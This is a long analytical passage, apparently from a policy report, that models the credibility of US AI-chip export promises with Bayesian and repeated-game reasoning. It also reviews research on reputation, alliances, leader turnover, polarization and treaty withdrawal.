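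With a longer record, each reversal lowers the estimate less. Beta(40,10) also gives an estimate of 0.80, but it takes four reversals, rather than one, to push that estimate below 0.75. An old ally of the United States and a new buyer could therefore start with the same opinion of Washington, see the same reversal, and respond differently. The size of the possible loss also matters. A buyer that can limit its loss to 3 needs p to be only 0.6, so it would keep relying after one reversal.

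The estimate can also stop changing. A partner that hedges can no longer observe whether the state keeps promises to it, so it has to learn from how the state treats others. Malaysia can watch South Korea's annual licences, but permission to equip a memory-chip plant in China is only a rough guide to permission to run a data centre in Johor.

The length of a promise makes a large difference to its credibility. If the chance of a reversal is q each year, independent of other years, a promise lasting n years survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a five-year promise to have a 0.75 chance of surviving, q must be below about 5.6% a year. At 10% the chance is 0.59, and at 20% it is 0.33. A state with a 20% reversal rate can make a credible promise for one year but not for two, since 0.8 is above the 0.75 threshold and 0.8² is only 0.64. The same reasoning applies to South Korea's move from an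 indefinite authorisation to annual licences. Seoul may find a one-year licence easier to believe in, but a company can't plan a ten-year factory around one.

These figures are slightly too pessimistic for a partner that does not know the reversal rate. If its prior for the chance that the promise survives each year is Beta(4,1), it should give a five-year promise a chance of 4/9, or 0.44, instead of 0.33. Each year without a reversal is evidence that the state is one of the steadier ones, so a reversal the next year becomes less likely. Still, 0.44 is well below 0.75. The calculation also assumes that a reversal in the fifth year costs as much as one in the first, although by then a data centre has earned back some of its cost.

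For a Malaysian investor, q is the chance that Washington reverses the particular rule the project depends on. That chance is lower than the reversal rate for chip policy as a whole, so putting the seven US chip reversals, which are spread across several policies, straight into either formula would overstate q.

### When an outside reversal can end a deal

In the learning model, only one side makes a promise. Relief and restraint promises usually bind both sides, and each decides every month or year whether to keep complying. Game theorists represent this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each side gets R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat. A side that cheats while the other complies gets T = 5. If either side cheats, the other punishes it by never cooperating again.

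After each round, there is also a probability q that a reversal from outside the deal ends cooperation for good. A new administration might scrap the policy, or another department might take it over for reasons unconnected with the agreement. From then on both sides get P, even though neither has cheated. The discount factor δ measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff today.

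Cooperation brings each side R − P more per round than mutual cheating does. Call the total value of that advantage V. It consists of this round's advantage, plus the discounted value of the next round if the deal survives:

V = (R − P) + δ(1 − q)V, so V = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Cheating brings T − P more than mutual cheating for one round, and nothing extra afterwards. Complying is therefore worthwhile if V is at least T − P, which simplifies to

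δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5.

When δ = 0.6 and there is no risk of reversal, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating 4, so both sides comply. At q = 10%, the left-hand side falls to 0.54 and cooperation is worth about 4.3, so it still holds. At q = 20%, the left-hand side is 0.48 and cooperation is worth only about 3.8, so each side does better by cheating immediately. Cooperation breaks down when the reversal rate exceeds about 17%.

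If one state often reverses its policies, the other has less reason to comply with an agreement, even if everyone is honest. The state with the stable policy may therefore be the one that cheats. Take the 2025 bargain over rare-earth magnets and chip-design software. Suppose Beijing trusted the US negotiators completely but expected another part of the US government to upset the arrangement within months. Beijing would then have less future cooperation to lose, and so less reason to keep exporting the magnets.

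Without the reversal risk, the condition is a standard result, and Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) tested it with money at stake in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*. With δ fixed at 0.75, their subjects first played a game in which cooperation was possible for any δ above 0.29, and then one in which it needed a δ of 0.86. Cooperation fell significantly in the second game under all four methods they used to represent an indefinite future.

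The experiment also bears on whether q and δ belong in the same formula. In theory, a 25% chance that the game will end has the same effect as valuing the next round 25% less. Fréchette and Yuksel's subjects treated the two slightly differently. They cooperated most when only the chance that the game would end reduced the value of the future, and more of them always cheated when the game was likely to last longer but its payoffs shrank. People may tolerate a risk of reversal a little better than the formula implies.

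Passing the 0.5 test does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating made sense even for players who were quite unsure what the other side would do. In the illustrative game, suppose a side that complies while the other cheats gets 0, and each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will cheat from the start. Starting to cooperate then requires δ(1 − q) to be at least 0.6, rather than 0.5. If δ is 0.6, any risk of reversal puts δ(1 − q) below that threshold.

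Players also responded more to the chance of another round as they gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increased cooperation at the start of a game from 49% to 62% among beginners, and from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth repeated game. Governments cannot practice a chip agreement fifteen times, so at first they may respond less to the value of future cooperation than the theory predicts.

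### When the government itself changes

Both models so far assume that the state making the promise remains the same kind of state. Game theorists use "type" to mean a player's hidden traits, such as whether a government tends to keep its word. In the classic reputation models a type is permanent, so an untrustworthy government imitates a trustworthy one for as long as it can, and a single betrayal exposes it forever. But a real state's type can change when its government loses an election, replaces ministers or changes its priorities.

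*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models a government whose trustworthiness can change. In each period, households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then decides how much to take. A trustworthy government always charges a moderate tax. An opportunistic one can charge the same tax or confiscate everything. At the start of each period there is a small chance that the government changes from one type to the other, and households can't see when it does. One can think of the households as investors in data centres, and of confiscation as cutting off chip supplies after they have built.

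To match the earlier example, let a household gain 2 if it produces and pays the moderate tax, and lose 6 if it produces and the government confiscates. It again needs a 0.75 chance of good treatment. Let an opportunistic government turn trustworthy with probability 10% per period, and a trustworthy one turn opportunistic with probability 5%. The moderate tax is 20% and the government's discount factor is 0.9. Phelan's equations then give this path after a betrayal:

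| Periods since the betrayal without another | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households producing | Chance of confiscation this period, as households see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 17% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 34% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 67% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 84% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 100% | 16% |
| 6 or more | 0.95 | 100% | 5% |

Trust collapses because, in this model, only an opportunistic government ever confiscates. A single confiscation therefore shows that the government is opportunistic, whatever its earlier record, and the only remaining reason to trust the state is the 10% chance that a better government has since taken over. Trust falls much further than in the learning model, where a long good record limits the loss.

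Trust returns slowly because opportunists sometimes behave well. If they always confiscated, one good period would prove that a government was trustworthy, so an opportunist would gain a great deal by behaving well once. If they always behaved well, households would trust them fully and confiscation would carry no penalty. Opportunists therefore have to be unpredictable, and households learn only a little from each good period. Households can never be certain that the government is trustworthy, since there is always a 5% chance that it has just turned opportunistic.

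As the row for period 5 shows, once all the households are producing, an opportunist has no more trust to gain and confiscates for certain at the first chance. A partner that waits for a clean record before committing fully may do so just when betrayal would be most profitable for an opportunist. Phelan notes that this result depends on assuming that everyone's behaviour responds only to the current level of trust. If households can coordinate based on the longer history, there are also equilibria in which an opportunist keeps behaving well after full trust returns.

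Phelan's model fits chip policy imperfectly. In the model, only an opportunistic government confiscates, but a government of either type may tighten a chip rule after a smuggling case. The more often trustworthy governments reverse a rule for good reasons, the weaker a reversal is as evidence of opportunism. Suppose a partner is 95% sure that a government is trustworthy, and that trustworthy governments reverse a chip rule 5% of the time and opportunistic ones 50% of the time. After a reversal, the partner should still be about 66% sure that the government is trustworthy.

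Phelan's trustworthy government also has no power to confiscate. No US administration is in that position, because BIS can revoke any licence without notice. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies a player that always gains something from betrayal, with only the size of the gain hidden. Such a player can still profit from winning trust. Its partners' beliefs affect its highest attainable payoff only through the smallest gain from betrayal that they consider possible. Reputation can therefore work even when the player is always tempted to betray, although Pei finds that in the best equilibria the player's conduct varies over time instead of settling into one steady pattern.

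In Phelan's model, frequent turnover helps a state regain trust after a betrayal, but it also makes a good record lose value sooner. If an opportunistic government has a 1% chance of turning trustworthy, instead of the original 10%, full production takes thirteen good periods to return instead of five. Partners forgive sooner when they have reason to think that the culprit has gone. With the original probabilities, knowledge of a government's type loses 15% of its value each period, so about half is left after four periods. If types changed three times as often, only 9% would be left.

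Foreign governments can watch an election, whereas households in Phelan's model cannot see the government change. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, studies two parties that want different policies and take turns in office. People who sign wage contracts before an election plan for an average of the two parties' policies, weighted by each party's chance of winning. Once they know the winner, the uncertainty ends until the next election.

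The same arithmetic applies to a supply promise. Suppose one party would approve 90% of a partner's chip licences and the other 50%. If each party is equally likely to win the election, the partner should plan on 70%. Before the vote, investors will not fund a data centre that needs 80% approval to break even, even though neither party has misled anyone. They would fund it only if the more generous party had at least a 75% chance of winning. A project that takes three years to build and ten to pay for itself will also span several elections, whoever wins the next one.

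*An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) explains why voters should not believe parties that promise moderation. A candidate gains votes by promising a compromise, but once in office has an incentive to follow their own preferred policy. Both parties would be better off if policy were less volatile. Parties that expect to face each other for decades can sometimes sustain a compromise, because each knows that if it abandons the compromise, the other will too. This threat does not restrain a president in a last term, who has no future in office to protect. Alesina and Spear propose that the party's next candidate compensate the president for restraint, and later be compensated by a successor in the same way. The arrangement fails if the candidate doubts that the successor will do so.

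However, frequent changes of power can sometimes encourage restraint. The lecture notes *Political Compromise* (Acemoglu, 2017) present a model in which several groups take turns governing. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the group in power is likely to lose it soon, because the others will then be able to punish it for taking too much. In another case, one party moderates its policy so that voters will keep its rival out. If the voters' preferred policy is at 0, the ruling party's is at 3 and the rival's is at −1, the ruling party moderates only if its discount factor is at least 0.56. If the rival's preferred policy is at −2 instead, a discount factor of 0.36 is enough, because losing office to that rival would hurt the ruling party more.

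These results are about domestic parties restraining each other. They help a foreign partner only if the parties' compromise includes the promise made to it, and both parties may think chips for Malaysia aren't worth a fight. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, found that even supermajority rules meant to restrain the party in power can reduce compromise.

### Clusters, disputes and rising stakes

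The calculation for a five-year promise treated each year's risk as independent, but a calm period followed by an unsettled one describes the chip record much better. The US reversed course seven times in about 50 months, an average of 14% a month. If that had been the true risk in every month, the chance of going 31 months without a reversal, as happened at the start, would have been about 1%.

Such regimes can arise even when the underlying shocks are independent. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) models public spending by successive governments that restrain themselves partly to avoid tipping the country into an irresponsible regime. A crisis with unusually large spending needs then breaks that restraint, and the regime changes. If chip policy works in a similar way, a partner should react more strongly to the first reversal after a long calm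 than the Beta rule suggests, because it may mark the start of a cluster. The partner should also give the whole cluster less weight once calm has clearly returned. That is hard to judge, since the ten months between the H200 rule and the remote-access rule might have looked like calm.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a reversal. The US total is two, seven or ten, depending on the definition. South Korea could treat the end of the Samsung and SK Hynix authorisation as a broken promise, which would lower its estimate from 0.80 to 0.67. A government that saw it as an ordinary licensing decision would stay at 0.80, and the two would then be on opposite sides of the threshold.

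Disagreement does more damage in the repeated game, because a side that wrongly believes the other has cheated will punish it. In the earlier case where δ = 0.6 and q = 10%, cooperation just holds. If there is also a 10% chance per round that one side misreads an innocent act as cheating, the effective value of the future falls from 0.54 to 0.49, which is too low to sustain cooperation. The dispute over whether the US software controls violated the Geneva truce shows how easily such a misreading can happen. The two governments later made further deals, which is a good reason to doubt that real punishments are permanent. Shorter punishments reduce the damage from a misreading, but they also deter cheating less.

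The examples hold the stakes constant, but trust also depends on them. If the loss from a reversal increases from 6 to 10, the reliance threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and a partner that trusted the state at 0.80 stops relying on it, although the state has done nothing. In the repeated game, raising the reward for cheating from 5 to 6 raises the requirement from 0.5 to 0.6, so a deal that could last despite a 10% reversal rate no longer can. Phelan acknowledges that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, which his model does not capture. He conjectures that people trust a government less when they can see that it is about to need the money.

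Changing stakes also affect how well a state's record predicts its behaviour. A state that kept its promises when few partners had built anything had little to gain from breaking them, so its conduct then is weaker evidence of what it will do once partners have built billions of dollars' worth of data centres.

### Reversals that follow a known rule

A promise can be conditional. Kydland and Prescott point out that a plan can specify in advance how policy will respond to events that everyone can observe. A partner then has to estimate how likely the triggering event is and how likely the state is to follow the rule.

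Suppose a supplier state promises chips unless inspectors find that the buyer has diverted them to a banned customer, and both sides put the yearly chance of such a finding at 10%. The buyer's prior for the state's reliability is Beta(4,1), which has a mean of 0.80. Its chance of receiving chips next year is therefore 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, just too low for it to rely on the promise. Then inspectors find a diversion, and the state suspends shipments for the stated period, as its rule requires. Because the buyer has seen the state follow its rule, its estimate of reliability rises to 5/6, and its chance of receiving chips next year rises to 0.75. The buyer should now be willing to rely on the promise, provided it does not also conclude that diversion is more common than it thought.

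Whether observers know the rule a state is following can therefore matter more than what the state does. Washington withdrew the design-software controls and suspended the Affiliates Rule as parts of bargains with China. If Beijing's estimate of Washington's reliability started at 0.80 and it counted both actions as kept promises, the estimate would rise to 0.86. A third country that started at the same estimate but knew nothing of the bargains would count two reversals and fall to 0.57. If Beijing also regarded the original software controls as a breach of the Geneva truce, its estimate would be 0.75, which is the threshold.

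For a reversal not to lower p, partners must know the rule beforehand and be able to check that the trigger occurred. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules so that any departure is obvious. They add that a legislature could delay rule changes by two years, except in emergencies. A rule can also be too permissive to build trust. Nearly any revocation of a licence complies with BIS's rules, so a foreign buyer that sees BIS comply learns almost nothing about whether its own licence will last.

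## Do governments judge each other by past behaviour, and who gets the blame?

In the learning model, a partner lowers its estimate after every reversal because it treats a state's record as evidence of what the state will do next. Political scientists have debated since the 1990s whether governments reason this way. Most of their evidence comes from military threats and alliances, and some of it applies to chips better than the rest.

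### The case against reputation

Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied how German leaders judged Britain and France during the crises of the 1930s. He found that they believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. If records mattered, the Germans should instead have become more dismissive each time the two countries gave way. His book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) added Western judgements of Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, and he again concluded that leaders in a crisis look at the present stakes and the forces on each side.

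In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, Press also noticed that the same leaders who ignored their enemy's record assumed the enemy was studying theirs. So even if a government worries a good deal about its reputation, that is not evidence that anyone else keeps track of it.

On Press's view, a promise can also lose credibility even if nobody has broken it. He and Jennifer Lind argue, for example, that with the Cold War long over, US allies in Europe and Asia have begun to question whether Washington would use nuclear weapons on their behalf. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarises their essay.

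Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, drew on psychology to question whether governments judge each other by past behaviour. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. When a rival backs down, a government is pleased and attributes the retreat to the situation, so the rival gets no reputation for weakness. When an ally breaks its word, the government is disappointed and concludes that the ally is unreliable. Mercer tested this on crises before the First World War, which are a small number of cases to support a general theory.

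Under his theory, a Malaysian official who lost access to chips would blame the American character, but would attribute a year of steady supply to Nvidia's need for sales. In the learning model, that official would count reversals but not kept promises, so trust could only fall. Beijing would likewise give Washington little credit for lifting the software controls in July 2025, because American manufacturers needed the magnets that China released in return.

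Press's approach requires a chip buyer to know what Washington will want next year, and the mixed signals of January 2026 showed how hard American interests in chip policy are to discern. A foreign government that can't observe those interests directly has to infer them, and the obvious evidence is Washington's past behaviour.

### What the record predicts

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) think Press looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. A leader who sees a rival back down concludes that the rival cares little about the issue. Later the leader may call the rival's interest weak without mentioning what led to that belief. A historian reading the minutes would then find a discussion of interests but no mention of the past behaviour behind it.

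Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and over Rhodesia that Britain would rather negotiate than fight over a colony. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials just repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. Britain did fight, so the foreign minister's prediction was wrong, but he had based it on Britain's past behaviour.

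Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001 to test whether states that gave way without fighting faced more challenges afterwards. A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to be the target of a new dispute as one that had not yielded for ten years. This estimate controls for relative power, alliances, distance and how many disputes the state usually got into. Third parties drew weaker lessons than participants did. When the researchers excluded the country that had won the original concession, the increase in risk fell from over 100% to about 60%.

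The main weakness is that states don't back down at random. A state in temporary decline may back down this year and be challenged next year because its neighbours can see the decline, which is Press's explanation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the effect when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, but this removes only permanent differences between countries, not temporary ones. In an exchange in War on the Rocks, a sceptic accepted that a state's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

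The dispute is partly about timing. In a crisis, troop movements and urgent messages give leaders new information that outweighs what they already knew. A ministry deciding whether to approve a data centre gets much less new information, and it is committing itself for ten years or more. Past conduct should therefore matter more in this decision than in the emergencies that Press studied.

### Partners change the terms

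Backing down from a threat also differs from breaking a promise. Research on alliances is closer to the chip case, because an ally has to decide in advance how far to rely on another state. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75% of the time.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that leaders who upheld their alliances when they had the opportunity were more likely to find new allies, and that leaders' records also affected their later disputes. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, object that Gibler's models leave out how power and democracy mediate the effect. A very strong state, for instance, might attract allies whatever it had done.

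*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi and colleagues, 2012) measured states' alliance histories between 1816 and 2000 and found that a reputation for upholding agreements significantly raised a state's chance of joining later alliances. A problem with both this study and Gibler's is that governments choose allies they already expect to be loyal, and the reason for that expectation, such as a shared enemy, may explain both the good record and the new alliance.

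States with bad records still find allies. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, studied alliances between 1919 and 2001 to find out why states sign with unreliable partners. They argue that states can accept risky allies as part of a diversified portfolio, as investors do with risky assets. States with poor records were more likely to end up in multilateral alliances, where one defection does less damage. States that had a bilateral alliance with an unreliable partner tended to sign more alliances with others. Narang and LeVeck also cite Mattes (2012), who found that states write more precise terms into agreements with partners that have let them down before, and tie those agreements to other issues.

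A similar pattern appears in lending. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, followed government borrowing over three centuries and found that investors charged untested governments higher interest rates, then lowered them as those governments repaid. The effect of the repayment record is hard to isolate because interest rates also reflect what investors know about a government's current finances. But sovereign debt resembles a supply promise in that the lender hands over the money first and then has to wait, as an investor in Johor does.

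So a search for countries that have stopped buying American chips would probably miss most of the damage from reversals. The alliance and debt studies suggest looking instead at the terms on which countries buy, such as how long a contract lasts, how many suppliers a buyer keeps, and what it demands in return for relying on one. The comparison is limited because a state choosing allies usually has several candidates, while a buyer of advanced AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia and may have to accept poor terms from a supplier it distrusts.

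### One reputation or several?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that a state has many reputations. When it breaks an agreement, other states should lower their trust only in those of its agreements that are vulnerable to the same kind of pressure and that it values no more highly than the one it broke. If a government abandons a fishing treaty because its fishing industry is in trouble, its neighbours should trust its other fishing agreements less, but they have no new reason to doubt its commitment to a defence pact that it needs to survive.

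The dispute data give this some support. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that had backed down over territory in the previous year was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the difference may arise because a border disputed last year is likely to be disputed this year too.

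Washington presents its chip controls as a security measure, and asked Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own sales on that basis. But it has also traded controls for magnets and taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. A Dutch official who in 2023 considered the controls as serious as a defence commitment had good reason by January 2026 to see them as closer to a tariff.

If foreign governments regard chip policy as trade policy, the reversals should do little harm to Washington's reputation for defending its allies. But they would weaken its requests for joint controls, as Chatham House warned.

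Downs and Jones's test also suggests judging each reversal by the pressure behind it rather than by its label. The H20 and H200 decisions brought in revenue and sales, so they are most relevant to whether Washington will keep refusing profitable exports. China's hold over rare earths lay behind the software and Affiliates Rule decisions, which should concern any ally that has joined a control Beijing wants removed. The remote-access rule of November 2026 followed worries about diversion, so it matters for promises to countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. All of these decisions are useful evidence for a South Korean manufacturer but of little use to a NATO planner.

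The separation does not hold if the fault lies in how the government makes decisions. BIS has the same power to revoke a licence whether the reason is revenue, magnets or smuggling. A partner that blames the reversals on American law or on one president's habits should also distrust promises on other subjects, as long as the same law or president governs them.

### Leader, party or state

McGillivray and Smith, in *Punishing the Prince* (2008), proposed that states punish the leader who broke a promise, rather than the country, by refusing to cooperate until that leader is replaced. Voters who want the benefits of cooperation then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, which gives leaders a reason to keep their promises. Chiba notes that several studies have found democratic leaders less likely to violate their international commitments, which fits the theory.

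Chip policy meets few of the theory's conditions. Voters in Ohio are unlikely to notice that a data centre in Johor has lost its licence, and a second-term president does not face re-election. Malaysia also can't easily refuse to deal with Washington until 2029, because it would lose the chips in the meantime. The theory's prediction that the next president gets a fresh start could still hold, since foreign governments can change their expectations without having punished anyone.

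Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two experiments on how much of a fresh start a new leader gives a country, reported in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). In August 2014 they gave 1,804 people recruited online a story about a dispute between Country A and Country B. They varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

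Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and at 80% if it had not. The balance of power between the two countries did not alter this effect. Where the leader had complete control, A's past behaviour changed estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over, so a little over half of the effect carried over to the new leader.

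A second experiment, in February 2015, used a realistic confrontation between the United States and Iran. A record of standing firm raised estimates of Iran's resolve by 34 points, from 32% to 66%. Having the same leader added 5 points to this effect if the leader had little influence and 11 if the leader had a lot. Renshon and colleagues put the effect under a new leader at 38 points, which can't be right if the average effect is 34 and having the same leader adds to it. A figure of about 30 would fit their other results and would mean that roughly four-fifths of the reputation survived a change of leader.

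Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's dispute data suggest that reputations last even longer. A state that had backed down was about as likely to face new challenges after the responsible leader left office as before. Estimates of how much of a state's record a new leader inherits thus range from about half to nearly all. But these estimates concern willingness to fight, and the experiments asked ordinary Americans to judge foreign countries in stories that stated the record plainly. A foreign ministry would have to find that record among years of other information.

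The difference matters a lot for recovery. In the earlier example, a partner that had seen three reversals needed eight kept promises before it would rely on the state again. If a change of leader reduced the weight of those reversals to 55%, the partner would need only four, but at 80% it would still need seven.

Renshon and colleagues explain the pattern by influence, arguing that observers attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions. President Trump announced the H200 sales himself, and the Treasury and the National Security Council took control of the remote-access rule from the Commerce Department, so a partner could reasonably attribute both actions to this president and his advisers. But the reputation could also attach to the presidency, because any successor will have the same power to rewrite chip rules overnight.

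### Reversals within one administration and between two

Three of the seven US reversals undid the Trump administration's own decisions, and the other four undid policies of earlier administrations. The two kinds of reversal should worry partners in different ways.

When a new administration scraps its predecessor's policy, foreign buyers know when to expect it, as in Alesina's model of elections. This kind of reversal mostly damages the credibility of long-term promises. It is also weak evidence of whether the new government keeps its own promises, since its predecessor made the broken one. *Terminating Alliances* found that states were more likely to break bilateral alliances opportunistically after a change in their power or domestic institutions, or after one of them formed a new outside alliance. An election that leaves the institutions intact is a smaller change, and the paper also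 found that democracy made violations less likely.

When an administration undoes its own decision, a partner gets no such warning. All three reversals of this kind came within about four months of the original measure, a record that makes even a one-year promise less credible. These reversals are also much harder to blame on the other political party, so partners learn more from them about the people now in office. If partners mostly blame those people, the damage should fade after they leave, whereas a habit of overturning predecessors' policies would outlast any single president.

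How the next administration treats the rules it inherits will help foreign governments decide whether to blame the leader or the American system. If it keeps most of the rules for a year or two, blaming the leader will look right. If it quickly dismantles them, even for good reasons, foreign governments will have more cause to blame the system.

### Does polarization make allies doubt the United States?

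Political polarization is one reason a partner might expect each new administration to undo the last one's work. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, tested its effect on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed on policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither text. All three groups then rated six statements from 1 to 7. In the table, a higher number is always more favourable to the United States.

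| What respondents judged | Average in the control group | Change after reading about policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The US would come to Britain's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 |
| The US maintains its foreign commitments | 3.24 | −0.03 |
| Britain should join the US in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18 |
| The US will be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22 |
| The US does what is right in the world | 3.29 | −0.20 |
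| Britain should look to the US for leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 |

The control group's answers fit Downs and Jones's argument fairly well. On average, its members doubted that the United States still kept its commitments to foreign countries, yet expected it to defend Britain.

Reading about policy disagreement had no statistically significant effect on either belief about existing commitments, but it lowered support for future partnerships. It made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six measures. Myrick concludes that the British worry more about swings in American policy than about Americans' dislike of each other. However, the effects are small, and the difference between the estimates for military aid and future agreements could be due to chance.

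Myrick also ran a version with 150 British members of parliament. Myrick reports in *Featured Graduate Student Research* that, across the two experiments, polarization harmed America's long-term reputation more than immediate confidence in its security commitments. The parliamentary sample is useful because legislators are closer to the people who would negotiate a chip agreement, although 150 of them are too few to measure a small effect very precisely.

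*Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025), a newer and larger study, found bigger effects. It surveyed 6,009 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom in August 2024. Each read about an imaginary US government in 2028, with randomly chosen details about its president, Congress and public. Respondents were 17.6 percentage points less likely to view that government favourably if the public was highly polarized, 14.6 points less likely if the president was very partisan, and 8.7 points less likely under divided government, where the president's party does not control Congress.

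The president's party made little difference, while a Democratic majority in Congress added 4.1 points. Respondents in these five countries apparently did not see either party's presidents as more reliable. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* (2026) therefore concludes that doubts about American reliability may persist even if the other party takes over. Webley-Brown and Sukin repeated the survey with 1,590 Americans and Britons in June 2025, after President Trump had returned to office, and got broadly similar results.

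These figures overstate how much polarization would harm a chip agreement. Liking a government is different from believing its promises, though the same divisions also lowered confidence in US nuclear deterrence. The text defined a very partisan president as one with "extreme" beliefs, which few people would welcome in any government. The main estimates also pool Americans with foreigners.

Surveys of American voters help test whether allies are right to worry. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) used four survey experiments to measure how far partisanship affects voters' support for defending South Korea. Webley-Brown and Sukin take the results to suggest that polarization may hinder US alliance commitments. But polarization can explain only part of the record on chips, since the Trump administration dropped its own software controls after five weeks without a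 rival party forcing it to.

### When is a reversal excused?

People judge some reversals more harshly than others, depending on the reason given and what was promised. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to use force and then did not. The president lost much less approval when he explained that new information had changed his mind. Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, compared this kind of reversal with one in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Respondents disapproved of both, but they disapproved more strongly of the president who had promised to act and did not.

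Both experiments measured Americans' opinions of their own president. Those opinions matter to foreigners only indirectly, because a leader who expects to lose support at home for changing course is less likely to do it. On chip controls, domestic and foreign audiences may want opposite things. An American who considers the controls vital will object when the president relaxes them, while a buyer in Johor will object when he tightens them. A president may therefore lose no support at home for the reversals that hurt foreign partners most.

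Some evidence suggests that governments also make allowances for each other. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, studied past alliance violations and the alliances that followed, and found that states give less weight to violations committed in harder times. They reason that a broken promise is informative about a state's reliability only if a more reliable state would have kept it. Tomz found the same in debt markets, where investors were more forgiving of governments that defaulted in a slump.

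But how much an excuse protects a state's reputation depends on whether audiences accept it over other accounts. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe a contest in which the violating state offers an explanation that limits the damage, while the media, activists and other political leaders may offer less flattering ones. In June 2025, Washington and Beijing had such a contest over the Geneva truce.

Some of the chip reversals are easier to excuse than others. BIS justified the licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours by the risk of diversion, and the public scandal over Megaspeed made that risk easier to believe. Diversion is a weaker excuse for the limits on cloud computing, because BIS's own advice had allowed it. The H200 decision came with a tariff and a sales cap, which made it look as if the terms of sale had changed more than the danger had.

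## What happened to trust after states left arms control agreements?

Arms control offers clearer examples of withdrawal than chip policy does, because governments made written promises to named partners and then publicly withdrew from them. The best statistical evidence covers treaties on all subjects, not only arms control. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that after a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with it, while countries outside the treaty did not change their behavior.

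### The states left behind

Schmidt used the United Nations' public register of treaties for 1945 to 2010, which records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. On 572 occasions, a state left a treaty unilaterally while others stayed bound. One departure makes others more likely, so Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

Schmidt matched each remaining member with up to five countries outside the treaty that were similar in power, trade, level of democracy and earlier treaty-making with the departing state. Schmidt then counted the treaties each country joined per year, including only those the departing state already belonged to. Over seven years, this number fell by an average of 7.9% among members relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

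The two groups had followed parallel trends before the exit, so the exit was probably not just a symptom of relations that had already worsened. The outsiders' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the learning model, because they saw the broken commitment too. Schmidt argues that governments react to being abandoned themselves and to the harm that follows. The effect was larger when a major power left, and it was about the same whether or not the departing state later changed its leader.

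France's withdrawal in 1966 from the treaty governing NATO forces on its soil fits this account. President Johnson ordered US officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms from France. Japan, which was outside the alliance, stayed quiet, and the Soviet ambassador said his government would gladly sign a treaty with France. By 1972, NATO members were again making treaties with France at the earlier level.

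Treaty counts are a rough measure of trust. A country may join a fisheries convention to cooperate with the other forty members, even if it distrusts one that recently left another treaty. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties and states that stopped complying without formally leaving. The sample leaves out the Iran deal, the Agreed Framework with North Korea and the US-Russian nuclear treaties.

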